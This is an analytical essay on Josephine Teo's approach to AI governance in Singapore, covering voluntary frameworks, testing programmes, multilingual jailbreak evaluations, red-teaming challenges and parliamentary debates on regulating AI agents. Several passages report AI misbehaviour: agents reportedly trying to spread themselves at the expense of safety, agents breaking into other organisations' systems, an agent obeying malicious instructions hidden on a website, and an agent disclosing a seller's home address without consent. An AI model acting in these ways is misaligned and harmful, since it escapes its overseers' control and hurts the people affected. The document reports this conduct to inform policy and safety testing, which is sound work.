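# Josephine Teo on AI governance and safety

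## Her offices and the policy tools she refers to

Josephine Teo has been Singapore's minister responsible for digital policy since May 2021. She heads the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until July 2024. Her work covers the digital economy, online regulation, cybersecurity and the government's own use of technology, and a growing share of it has concerned artificial intelligence since ChatGPT was released. Singapore does not build the most capable AI models, but its government has tried to influence how companies use and test them, mostly through voluntary guidance. Teo has explained and defended this approach at home and abroad, often referring to a few policy tools with similar names.

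### Her offices

Teo has sat in Parliament since 2006 for the governing People's Action Party. She was Minister for Manpower before becoming Minister for Communications and Information on 15 May 2021, in a reshuffle that the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (April 2021)* (2021). The same reshuffle put her in charge of the Smart Nation Initiative, the government's digitalisation programme, and of the Cyber Security Agency. She kept a second post at the Ministry of Home Affairs, which deals with public security, until May 2025.

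In September 2023 the government announced that it would merge the office running Smart Nation with the digital development side of Teo's ministry. According to MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (2023), the enlarged group would formally belong to the Prime Minister's Office, but Teo's ministry would administer it from 23 October 2023.

The ministry's new name took effect on 8 July 2024. In *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024), the Prime Minister's Office linked the change to the ministry's role in driving the "national digital agenda" and kept its existing duties in information policy, media and public communications. Teo called the renaming a "meaningful and timely move" in a Facebook post (Chua, 2024). A month later, MDDI (2024) explained the change more fully to Parliament, listing "shoring up AI governance" among the tasks that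 had widened the ministry's scope.

Her Smart Nation title has changed over time. The Cabinet list of May 2024 had her "assisting and advising the PM" on Smart Nation strategy, and since 23 May 2025 she has been Minister-in-charge of Cybersecurity and the Smart Nation Group. When Prime Minister Lawrence Wong presented his new Cabinet that month, he said she would stay at MDDI, where her work included "our AI strategies" (*Remarks by PM Lawrence Wong at the Press Conference*). The July 2026 reshuffle did not change her posts. The Parliament of Singapore's biography, *Mrs Josephine Teo*, dates her present ministerial title from May 2021, three years before that title existed. She has the older title in her speeches from before July 2024.

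### The tools she cites

The oldest of these tools, the Model AI Governance Framework, predates her tenure. Singapore released the first edition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and the second a year later, with a foreword by her predecessor, S. Iswaran. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued the framework. Under Singapore law, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) serves as the PDPC. IMDA is an agency under Teo's ministry and produces most of the country's AI guidance. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), covers four areas: who inside an organisation answers for its AI, how far humans take part in decisions, how staff select and maintain the models, and what the organisation tells the people affected. For example, a bank using AI to process loan applications would consider how likely and severe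 harm to an applicant might be, and set the level of human involvement to match. A companion guide helps organisations compare their practices with the recommendations.

PDPC describes the framework as voluntary and warns that adopting it does not excuse a company from existing law, including the separate rules that may apply in finance, healthcare and legal services. Following the framework has the modest benefit of making it easier for a company to show that it handled data responsibly. The 2020 edition leaves out legal liability, the effect of AI on jobs and the danger of malicious use of AI, all serious questions for a minister in Teo's position.

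Two later versions extend the framework to newer kinds of AI. In 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation (described below) published one for generative AI, systems that produce content such as text and images. Its nine parts include incident reporting, security and content provenance (tracing where content came from). In January 2026 Teo announced a version for agentic AI, systems that carry out actions such as making payments with little human supervision. Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework* describes both versions, though it dates the original framework to 2020, the year of the second edition. IMDA revised the agentic version in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). This version is also guidance, and *IMDA updates Model AI Governance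 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes its contents as recommendations to organisations that deploy agents.

AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that Singapore introduced in 2022. Companies use it to test their own AI systems against principles such as fairness and robustness (performing reliably when conditions change). They can show the results to customers or use them to fix their systems. Using the toolkit is voluntary, and a good result is not a licence from a regulator.

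The Singapore AI Safety Institute tests AI models and studies their risks. It grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which researches privacy protection and related technologies. Teo announced the centre in June 2022, with S$50 million of public money. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the centre's role as the institute to 22 May 2024. The centre does the technical work, while IMDA handles policy and relations with similar institutes abroad.

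Much of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's testing concerns languages other than English, where safety measures that work in English may fail. According to its *About Us* page, its staff have worked with their Japanese counterparts on translating safety tests, and with Canada's institute on whether language models that grade other models' answers judge consistently across languages. With South Korea's institute, they tested whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. The institute also studies social effects such as emotional dependency on AI. Researchers and companies can use the resulting methods and findings, as can officials writing guidance. The institute does not describe having any power to demand access to a model or block its release.

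The Singapore Consensus is a document that sets out priorities for AI safety research. It came out of the second Singapore Conference on AI, a meeting of researchers that the government hosted in April 2025. The first conference, in December 2023, had produced twelve questions about AI's future. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) explained that the second was meant to agree on a "roadmap" for research. She told the researchers that Singapore has long held high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance, but that the science of AI safety is "still in its early stages". The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who have warned about the risks of advanced AI. It also included Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and this mix gives the document some diplomatic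 use as well. Researchers might consult it when choosing problems, and funders when deciding what to fund, but it does not bind them or any government.

### Whose words they are

"Teo said" is accurate for statements from her speeches, her social media posts, and interviews such as the one Siew (2026) published in *Q&A*. On 2 October 2026, for example, she posted on Facebook and LinkedIn about how Singapore should protect itself against AI threats. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) quoted the posts at length.

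Parliamentary answers need more careful attribution. Members address their questions to the minister, but a written answer goes out in the ministry's name. When Neil Parekh, a member of Parliament, asked in 2024 why the ministry had changed its name, the published reply was headed "MDDI's response", referred throughout to "the Ministry" and identified no speaker. Such a reply is good evidence of policy but rather poor evidence of how Teo herself argues, so it should be attributed to MDDI. Junior ministers sometimes deliver the oral answers. Tan Kiat How, Rahayu Mahzam and Jasmin Lau have all held such posts at her ministry, and their statements in Parliament should be attributed to them by name.

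The Cabinet is collectively responsible to Parliament, as the Prime Minister's Office notes in *The Cabinet* (2026), so statements by the prime minister or the foreign minister set out Singapore's position, and Teo shares responsibility for it. But those statements are not her words, and news reports often mix them with hers. Between quotations from her October posts, for example, Chee mentions that Singapore had just joined the European Union and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That call was a position of the Singapore government, whatever part Teo played in it. A headline that ends with her name, like CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), does not by itself show whether she spoke, posted or left the answer to her ministry.

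Collective responsibility also means that her speeches show which arguments she chose to make for a policy, but not whether the policy was her idea or whether she would have chosen it if the decision had been hers alone.

### Her starting point in June 2023

On 7 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Teo spoke at Asia Tech x Singapore, the government's annual technology conference, which includes a conference on AI. In *Transcript of Speech by Minister for Communications and Information*, Teo (2023) joked that a year earlier people might have taken ChatGPT for a dating app. The month before the speech, she had visited San Francisco, where start-up founders were building prototypes over the weekend from academic papers published on the Friday. She called the speed and scale "nothing short of stunning". Some of the people she met there were exploring other ways of building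 AI and had warned her about its dangers, though she did not say which ones.

For listeners outside the technology world, she compared AI to electricity, which is of little use until it powers an appliance. She said AI supplies something like human intelligence, possibly of a very high order and at much lower cost. That would matter especially to Singapore, where "human capital makes all the difference". She hoped AI would support workers rather than replace them. She also used the comparison to warn that misusing AI can do great harm, just as a badly used appliance can electrocute someone. She concluded that people need guardrails to help them use AI responsibly, and that AI products should be safe by design.

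Most of the speech was about putting AI to use. Teo thought the government should go first, since it can see the scale of public problems and has the resources to experiment on them. She cited agencies that had used machine learning since 2015 to process residents' reports of broken swings and street lamps, customs officers who used AI to find anomalies in cargo scans, and a phishing detector that checked 120,000 websites a day for fraudulent copies. She also saw uses for AI in healthcare for an ageing population, energy use in buildings, and tutoring for disadvantaged children. She said the government should also build up skills, including among people without formal qualifications, and "shield society from the most serious AI risks". She added that it could do none of this without companies and researchers.

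On safety, she mainly argued that it need not slow adoption. She said that brakes, speed limits, seat belts and airbags give people confidence on the road, and that safety mechanisms and shared standards would do the same for AI. The comparison also supports mandatory rules, a conclusion she did not draw. Speed limits are law, and most countries require drivers to wear seat belts, whereas a company could decline every AI instrument she went on to describe. She came closest to explaining this difference when she said that effective safeguards "will take time and good research to discover". That is a fair reason not to fix detailed technical standards too early, but a weaker one for letting companies skip tests that already exist.

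In keeping with this view, Teo announced that Singapore would make AI Verify open source, so that anyone could use the code and add to it. More than 50 companies had shown interest in the toolkit by then, though she still called it a "minimum viable product", an early version with just enough features to be useful. A new AI Verify Foundation, whose members included IBM, Google, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the AI company Aicadium, would decide how to develop it further. Teo expected outside expertise to produce better tests. It probably does, but Google and Microsoft also sell AI systems of the kind the toolkit tests, and she did not discuss that conflict of interest. The same day, IMDA and Aicadium published a discussion paper on the risks of generative AI, which she hoped would start a conversation about guardrails.

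She proposed no new law. She mentioned international cooperation in one sentence near the end, saying she hoped Singapore would become "a vibrant node within a global network" working on trusted AI and its responsible use.

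## Trust and testing as the basis of practical governance

Teo's road-safety comparison of June 2023 contained most of an argument that she has since repeated and developed. The argument is that AI will bring Singapore large public benefits only if many people and organisations use it, and they will not rely on it for anything important unless they trust it. That trust requires safeguards that work, and nobody can tell whether they work without testing AI in the settings where people use it. A government that wants wider use of AI should therefore also want more safety testing.

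She made the first point at a Fortune magazine conference in July 2025, where she called AI a general-purpose technology that should spread across many industries (MDDI, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, 2025). She expected companies to find the commercial uses themselves, and wanted the government to make sure AI also reached public healthcare, transport and policing.

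She warned at the same event that if AI causes harm and people grow wary, it is "much harder to recover from that sort of loss of momentum". The premise that use depends on trust is the one most open to doubt. People use plenty of products they distrust, such as social media, for convenience or because their friends are there. A company can also win trust through good marketing without testing anything. The premise is more convincing for a hospital or a bank, which has to answer for its mistakes and will want evidence before it buys.

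Teo's clearest example of the need for testing is a bank that uses AI to approve credit. In MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit* (2025), she asks how a customer could know that the system is not "tilted against" them, and answers that the bank needs a proper process for testing fairness. A general promise of responsible AI would not help this customer, because what counts as responsible depends on the application.

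Teo (2026) made this argument most fully on 18 May 2026, in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. She told AI safety researchers that safety is "not viewed as a brake on innovation" and is part of Singapore's "value proposition". Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI, so she wants it to compete by being a place where companies and researchers can trust how AI is governed. Two days later she cited Nvidia's new research lab as an example of a leading company deepening its presence, and credited Singapore's global connections and its record of trusted technology adoption. Nvidia may have had other reasons, and she gave no evidence of how much the record of trusted adoption mattered.

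### The three Paris initiatives

In February 2025 Teo took three projects to the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed AI summits in Britain and South Korea. The projects illustrate what she means by a "practical" approach.

The Global AI Assurance Pilot matched organisations that had built generative AI into their work with specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms, across ten industries. About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including the United States, Germany and Taiwan. One pair tested a chatbot for passengers at Changi Airport, and others tested a tool that summarises medical reports and an assistant for detecting money laundering. The AI Verify Foundation noted that sixteen of the applications were already in use, mostly with a person checking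 the output.

The participants found that ready-made test questions were rarely much use, except for checking whether a public-facing application produced unsafe content, so they usually had to write test data for the particular job. They also learned to check an application's intermediate steps, since a test of the final answer may not show where a mistake began. Many used a second language model to grade the answers, which is quick and cheap but requires people to check the grading. These findings concern how to test, and a pilot with 17 willing participants could not show how reliable AI applications are in general. The pilot led to a voluntary starter kit for testing four risks, which AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists as hallucination (confident false output), undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack.

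In the second project, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with Japan and other countries as part of its testing in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts for the tests. Some asked for help with violent crime, other crimes, invasions of privacy or breaches of intellectual property. Others were "jailbreaks", meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Human reviewers judged whether each response was safe and relevant.

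On average they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model was which. Results in other languages were generally a little lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable responses only about half the time.

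The exercise also compared the human reviewers with an AI judge. They disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often, the disputed response began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The AI judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. These disagreements are a reason for caution about automating safety testing in Asian languages.

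The exercise had limits. Most languages had few reviewers, and the reported results come from a single run in each language. The tests also leave open the question Teo raised in Paris about an application giving medical advice in Japanese, Korean or Malay, because a model may refuse to help with crimes in Malay and still get a drug dose wrong. Singapore has since led a similar exercise on AI agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which used two AI judges to improve the check on the grading.

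The third project was a report on a "red-teaming" challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. IMDA ran the challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation. Participants looked for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists the four models tested: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya, and SEA-LION, a model built in Singapore for Southeast Asian languages.

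According to Campaign Asia, 54 experts in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine countries took part in person and produced 1,335 successful exploits, meaning responses that showed bias. More than 300 people from seven countries joined online and made 3,104 submissions, of which the organisers confirmed 1,887, or about 61%. A single prompt was enough in 86.1% of the bias incidents, so an ordinary user could run into such a response without trying. The figures don't show how often that happens, because the participants were looking for bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second challenge, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in finished applications.

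All three projects let people other than the AI developers examine working systems and publish what they learned about testing. This is useful, especially for languages that developers may neglect. But none required a developer to fix a model or a company to withdraw an application.

### The 2025 and 2026 Asia Tech x Singapore speeches

Teo's May 2025 speech at Asia Tech x Singapore, *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, was still mostly about adoption. About 50,000 public officers, a third of the total, were using the government's own version of ChatGPT each month, and she argued that governments regulate better when they have first-hand experience. She also announced that AI Verify now covered newer risks such as hallucinations and leaks of personal data. Officials had matched it against a similar framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology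 so that companies operating in both countries would have less work.

She was more open about the difficulties than in 2023. She said safety science "still has quite some way to go" and warned of "powerful incentives to take excessive risks with AI", without saying whose incentives she meant. If the incentives are that powerful, they are a problem for a voluntary system, because some companies will skip the tests, possibly including those taking the largest risks.

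By the 2026 conference, the government's plans for AI had become much larger. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, Teo (2026) described national "missions" to transform connectivity, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance, which make up more than 40% of Singapore's economy. She said that AI used in Singapore "must be worthy of trust". Meeting that standard requires more than public confidence, since people can trust an unsafe system. She also admitted that governance approaches were "far from settled" while the stakes were rising.

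Her answer was to publish guidance early and keep revising it. The May revision of the framework for AI agents added examples from companies such as PwC and Workday. In 2023 she had said that AI products should be safe by design, but she now said that much work and international cooperation would be needed before anyone could be assured of that.

The main practical change that month was a new programme to accredit independent testing firms. Teo told the safety researchers about it, saying that companies willing to test their AI naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?" The AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) explains that accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of testing. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot, so the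 programme began with firms the government already knew. Accreditation helps companies choose a competent tester, but they can still decide not to hire one.

### Her growing concern about agents

In October 2025, Teo called for collective action to govern agentic AI and quantum computing "before they govern us" (Roy Choudhury, 2025, *Agentic AI, quantum represent extraordinary moment in tech, says Singapore's Digital Minister*). In her May 2026 speech to researchers, she spoke at more length about her worries, including fake content and scams, cyberattacks, lost jobs, and dependence on a few foreign companies whose systems Singapore cannot fully inspect. She also mentioned loss of control over AI, citing studies that suggest some agents try to spread themselves at the expense of safety. She asked the companies building the most powerful systems to be open about those systems' capabilities,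 limits and safeguards.

On 21 July Teo told an IBM event that the errors and risks of AI agents are "honestly not completely well understood". She added that it would be "quite a long time" before people appreciated the range of problems (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). According to Fintech News Singapore, her reason was that most existing risk frameworks assume that a human takes part in the decision, whereas companies design agents to decide on people's behalf. She advised organisations to define each agent's purpose, set suitable controls, prepare to contain problems and test before deployment.

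She said this six months after Singapore published its guidance on agents. Issuing guidance on a risk that nobody fully understands is reasonable if the government keeps revising the guidance, as it has done. Because that understanding is incomplete, a company could follow the guidance carefully and still have an unsafe agent.

IMDA's guide to testing agents, released in October, deals with part of this problem. It tells testers to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as the result. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that, while handling an online sale, shared the seller's home address with a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A tester who checked only whether the sale was progressing might have passed the agent.

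Teo made her later statements after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems. Chee attributes the new scrutiny of AI safety to these disclosures.

### The aviation comparison

On 17 September Teo wrote on LinkedIn that trust is "an essential requirement" for a technology that people regularly rely on (summarised in Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She used civil aviation to explain what trust requires. Thousands of standards and regulations cover how companies build and service aircraft and how authorities manage airports and airspace. Without them, Teo argued, neither passengers nor crew would board, and the industry would never have grown. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote.

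The comparison suits her argument because strict safety rules helped make flying ordinary. But those rules are binding, like the speed limits in her 2023 comparison. A regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, pilots and maintenance engineers need licences, and official investigators examine serious accidents. The AI tools Teo named in the same post do not bind companies in this way. They were AI Verify, the governance frameworks and the AI Safety Institute. The accredited testers bring Singapore slightly closer to the aviation system, though that system also requires the aircraft itself to be certified.

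Teo replies, as she did in 2023, that safeguards need time and research. She wrote that those for advanced AI are "still taking shape". In February, the MP Cai Yinzhou had asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. Teo's ministry gave a similar answer, that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing" (MDDI, 2026).

This point has some merit. An airliner has one main job and its worst failures are obvious, but a language model may draft emails in one office and summarise patients' records in another. Certifying the model alone would not show that it was safe for either use. This is a good reason to test applications, as the 2025 pilot did.

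Aviation's history suggests, however, that governments can impose some binding duties before the science matures. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, almost three decades before engineers learned from the Comet airliner crashes how metal fatigue can destroy a pressurised cabin. Regulators started with what they knew and tightened the rules as investigators learned from accidents. A government could likewise require companies to keep records of what their AI agents do, or to let investigators in after a serious failure, without first settling how to measure an AI model's safety. Teo's phrase "in time" leaves open which duties could come early, although CNA reported in October that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

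### Slowing AI development

Five days before the aviation post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead two of Anthropic's main competitors, supported him, while US President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. Teo has not taken a side. She wrote that as AI grows more capable "its safeguards must keep pace", which could mean slower development or faster work on safety. She described only faster work on safety for Singapore, with safeguards built alongside adoption.

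In her July interview with Siew, Teo was asked whether Singapore was adapting to AI fast enough. Explaining why the government keeps updating its national strategy, she said that speed is "not such a good thing" for a country going the wrong way. In that context, the remark has little bearing on how fast Anthropic or OpenAI should train new models.

Teo's argument about trust doesn't settle whether she should support a slowdown either. If trust depends on safeguards and safeguards take time, there is a case for waiting before releasing more powerful systems. But she also believes that a country with few resources needs AI for its productivity and public services, and she wants leading AI companies to set up in Singapore. Both are reasons for her to be careful about endorsing a slowdown.

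### Several layers of defence

Teo's posts of 2 October dealt with people to whom the trust argument does not apply. A bank tests its AI partly to keep its customers, an incentive that a criminal using AI to break into the bank does not have. She called the developers' own safeguards important but insufficient. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) lists content filters, user verification and testing before release. Malicious users can avoid these by downloading an openly available model and running it themselves, so that the developer cannot see what they are doing.

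Teo wrote that "no single safeguard will be enough." She asked for stronger cyberdefences, clear limits on what AI can do, human oversight, and the ability to test and monitor AI as it changes. Since many AI incidents involve cyberattacks, she saw "no better alternative" for Singapore than to strengthen its defences. She said organisations could begin with the AI tools they already had, even without access to the most advanced models. The Cyber Security Agency has advised them to patch weaknesses, watch their networks for unusual behaviour and use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

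Other layers are meant for agents that go wrong without their users having any criminal intent. Teo's example was a shopping agent that follows malicious instructions hidden on a website and buys the wrong thing or gives away personal details. She wanted safeguards and human oversight to increase with the harm an action could do, so that an agent would need a person's approval for high-risk tasks.

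This is a more complete account of safety than the business case she usually makes, because it also covers harm to people who never chose to use the AI. Her view of what should happen to the open models themselves is less clear. Singapore publishes some of its own, including SEA-LION, which developers had downloaded more than 200,000 times by May 2025. Teo has described it as modest in size and useful to companies working in the region's languages, so she has good reason not to object to open release itself. In the posts, as Chee reports them, she asked Singapore to prepare for the misuse of open models but proposed no limit on releasing the most powerful ones.

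## When she says AI needs legislation

Singapore has no general AI law. At the end of May 2024, Teo said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* that the government had "no immediate plans" to introduce one. She still saw a role for regulation, and listed laws Singapore had already passed on personal data, online falsehoods, cybersecurity, harmful content and online crime. More were coming on digital infrastructure, redress for victims of online harms, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). *Singapore's three-pronged approach to AI governance doesn't include an overarching AI law* (Damazo-Santos, 2024) sums up her approach as suitable laws, research into the risks, and practical guidance.

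An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch, a legal news site, defended the decision in nearly the same words and cited existing laws as one reason for it. If a law already forbids a harm, causing it with AI breaks that law, and a separate AI act may add little. Another commentary on the site compared Singapore's approach with those of other governments. China and the European Union have both written rules for particular applications, such as content recommendation systems on online platforms. Some governments have extended data protection law to AI. The EU has also passed a general AI Act, which regulates systems according to their risks, and Singapore has chosen not to copy it.

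### The ministry's test

In its updated national AI strategy, the government promises to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". In July 2026 Alex Yeo, an MP from the governing People's Action Party (PAP), asked which risk factors or thresholds would lead it to do so. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July that the need for regulation depends on how an organisation deploys the AI, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It said the government would act in good time where those measures fall short "and a suitable response can be designed".

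The words about a suitable response amount to a demanding fourth condition. Even if a risk were serious and no existing law covered it, officials could still hold back because they did not know what rule to write.

These are sensible things to consider, but the reply contains no thresholds for how much harm is too much or how badly an existing measure has to fail. So two reasonable officials could apply the test to the same AI system and reach opposite conclusions.

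MDDI added that sector-specific guidelines complement the laws. Organisations may not have to comply with them at first, but regulators learn from how they work and can use that experience when they consider future policies. The ministry's examples were guidelines on AI risk from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, and the health ministry's guidelines on AI in healthcare.

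### Hiring, scams and elections

The ministry illustrated its test with three cases, and existing law works better in some of them than in others.

The Workplace Fairness Act's requirements for fair, merit-based employment also cover employers who use AI to choose staff. If a company's software rejects applicants because of their age, the company is responsible. But in July 2026 the ministry described the Act as "upcoming", nine months after first listing it among laws that cover AI risks. Parliament passed the main provisions in January 2025, and the government expects them to take effect by the end of 2027, at first only for employers with at least 25 staff. Applicants may also never find out that software made the decision, and would then struggle to show discrimination.

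Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight when a fully automated system makes a decision that materially affects someone, such as whether to hire them. The ministry did not answer directly.

Scams are a better example of its approach. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police act against online scams, for instance by ordering a platform to disable an account. The Act applies whether a person or a language model wrote the messages, so the police don't first have to prove that AI was involved. However, it does not require AI developers to design their models to resist misuse.

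The government decided that existing law was not enough for elections. *Singapore minister says future without international AI framework 'messy'* (Kok, 2024) reported Teo saying in July 2024 that Singapore needed specific laws on election deepfakes. Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act that October. It bans online election advertising that uses digitally generated or altered content to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not, if the result is realistic enough for people to believe. The ban runs from the day the writ of election is issued until polls close, and it applies whether the fake flatters or damages the candidate. Teo justified the law by arguing that voters need a truthful picture of the candidates and that deepfakes threaten the integrity of elections.

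Singapore already had a law that lets officials order corrections to online falsehoods. But a campaign there can last as little as nine days, so a convincing fake could reach many voters before a correction did. This is a good reason for a ban that applies from the start of the campaign.

The election law also weakens the argument that legislation must wait until the technology stabilises. Parliament acted before a deepfake had disrupted a Singapore election and before anyone had a fully reliable way to detect deepfakes. It could act early because the harm was narrow and easy to describe.

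### Questions about agents

MPs have asked about AI regulation since at least April 2023. That November, Louis Chua of the opposition Workers' Party asked what would follow the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. MCI (2023) referred him to four earlier replies. *Government’s Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (Leader of the Opposition, 2023) lists them by title, including one on the feasibility of a body to regulate AI.

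In October 2025 the Workers' Party's Andre Low asked for the government's specific plan to regulate the high-risk capabilities of AI agents, and whether it would seek legal powers over what AI does as well as the content it generates. MDDI (2025) answered that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges", so existing laws and guidelines applied. It said it was reviewing how to strengthen them for systems with more autonomy, and that government agencies were running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly. It did not say whether the plan would include new legal powers.

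The government published its framework for agents three months later. In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou, a PAP member, asked about mandatory content filters and watermarks, and MDDI replied that standards were still developing. Indonesia and Malaysia had recently blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. Cai also asked how MDDI would audit AI models available in Singapore for compliance with its governance framework. MDDI pointed to its guidelines and testing tools, and to online safety codes and a forthcoming law for victims of online harm, but did not describe an audit.

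Some of the pressure for stronger rules came from Teo's own party, the PAP. *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), an article in the party's magazine, Petir, reports that Christopher de Souza and Sharael Taha called for stronger safeguards and accountability during the March budget debates. Teo promised in that debate to "progressively strengthen safeguards" for high-risk systems such as frontier models (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, 2026). She gave no timetable and did not say whether the safeguards would be compulsory.

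On 6 May, Sylvia Lim, who chairs the Workers' Party, asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. She also asked how the ministry would ensure "meaningful human accountability" when organisations had no explicit duty to disclose that they were using agents. In reply, MDDI (2026) said that organisations should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell people at the outset that they are dealing with an agent. It did not name a trigger for enforceable standards, but said that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would adjust the framework as necessary.

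Cai returned to the subject in August, asking what standard of care applies to organisations whose agents act without human review of each decision, and whether the ministry would introduce mandatory requirements where the consequences could be serious. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's main expectations and referred him to its July reply to Yeo, which had given no threshold. The standard of care matters because someone harmed by an agent may sue for negligence, and a court would have to decide what a careful organisation would have done. A judge might treat the framework as evidence of good practice, which would give it some legal weight. The ministry did not say whether it expected this.

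Cassandra Lee, also of the PAP, made a narrower proposal in September. IMDA had just published voluntary guidelines on what organisations should disclose about their chatbots, and she asked whether basic disclosures would become mandatory in sensitive areas such as healthcare or services for children. MDDI (2026) answered with the same three factors it had given Yeo. It had now given them, directly or by reference, to three MPs in three months without showing how they would lead to a decision on any of the uses the MPs raised.

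### What the agentic framework asks of organisations

The framework is much more specific than these replies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to first consider what an agent can do, whether its actions are reversible, and how much it decides for itself, and then to limit its access to tools and data. For example, an agent that can only read a customer database is less dangerous than one that can change it.

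Human supervision of an agent can range from approving every action to only watching and perhaps checking the records afterwards. IMDA also describes arrangements in between, in which the agent needs approval at important steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. It recommends human approval for any high-stakes or irreversible action.

A clerk who approves hundreds of an agent's payments a day may start to assume they are all correct, a tendency known as automation bias. The clerk's approval is then a weak safeguard. IMDA therefore advises organisations to audit the human oversight as well as the agent, for instance by recording how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves everything within seconds is probably not checking carefully.

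Before deploying an agent, organisations should test whether it completes its tasks accurately, follows company policy and uses its tools properly. They should introduce it gradually, keep monitoring it, and tell users what it can do, what data it can see and what they are responsible for. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent once an organisation has many.

This is useful advice, but each organisation decides what counts as high stakes. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports Teo saying in January that agents may be a poor choice for certain transactions, and that people should still be able to deal with a human if they wish. The framework does not give anyone a legal right to insist on one.

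### Binding duties in cybersecurity

The government relies less on voluntary measures when AI threatens essential services. On 5 May 2026 several MPs asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software weaknesses by itself. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state at Teo's ministry, replied orally (MDDI, 2026).

According to MDDI (2026), the government had no access to Mythos and could not test it. Tan Kiat How called the model part of a continuing trend, since other models already had comparable abilities. The Cyber Security Agency was writing that day to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind services such as power and banking. It was also reviewing the owners' legal obligations, because AI lets attackers exploit a weakness faster than owners usually repair it. The Cybersecurity Act allows the agency to issue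 directions to these owners and enforce them.

Here the government was willing to revise binding duties while the technology was still changing. It could do so because the duties fall on the owner of a power grid or payment system, whatever AI model an attacker uses. These duties protect essential services, but they do not require AI developers to keep their agents under control.

Tan Kiat How also told Parliament that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run a cyberattack from start to finish, but that this was "a matter of time". The following month an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database.

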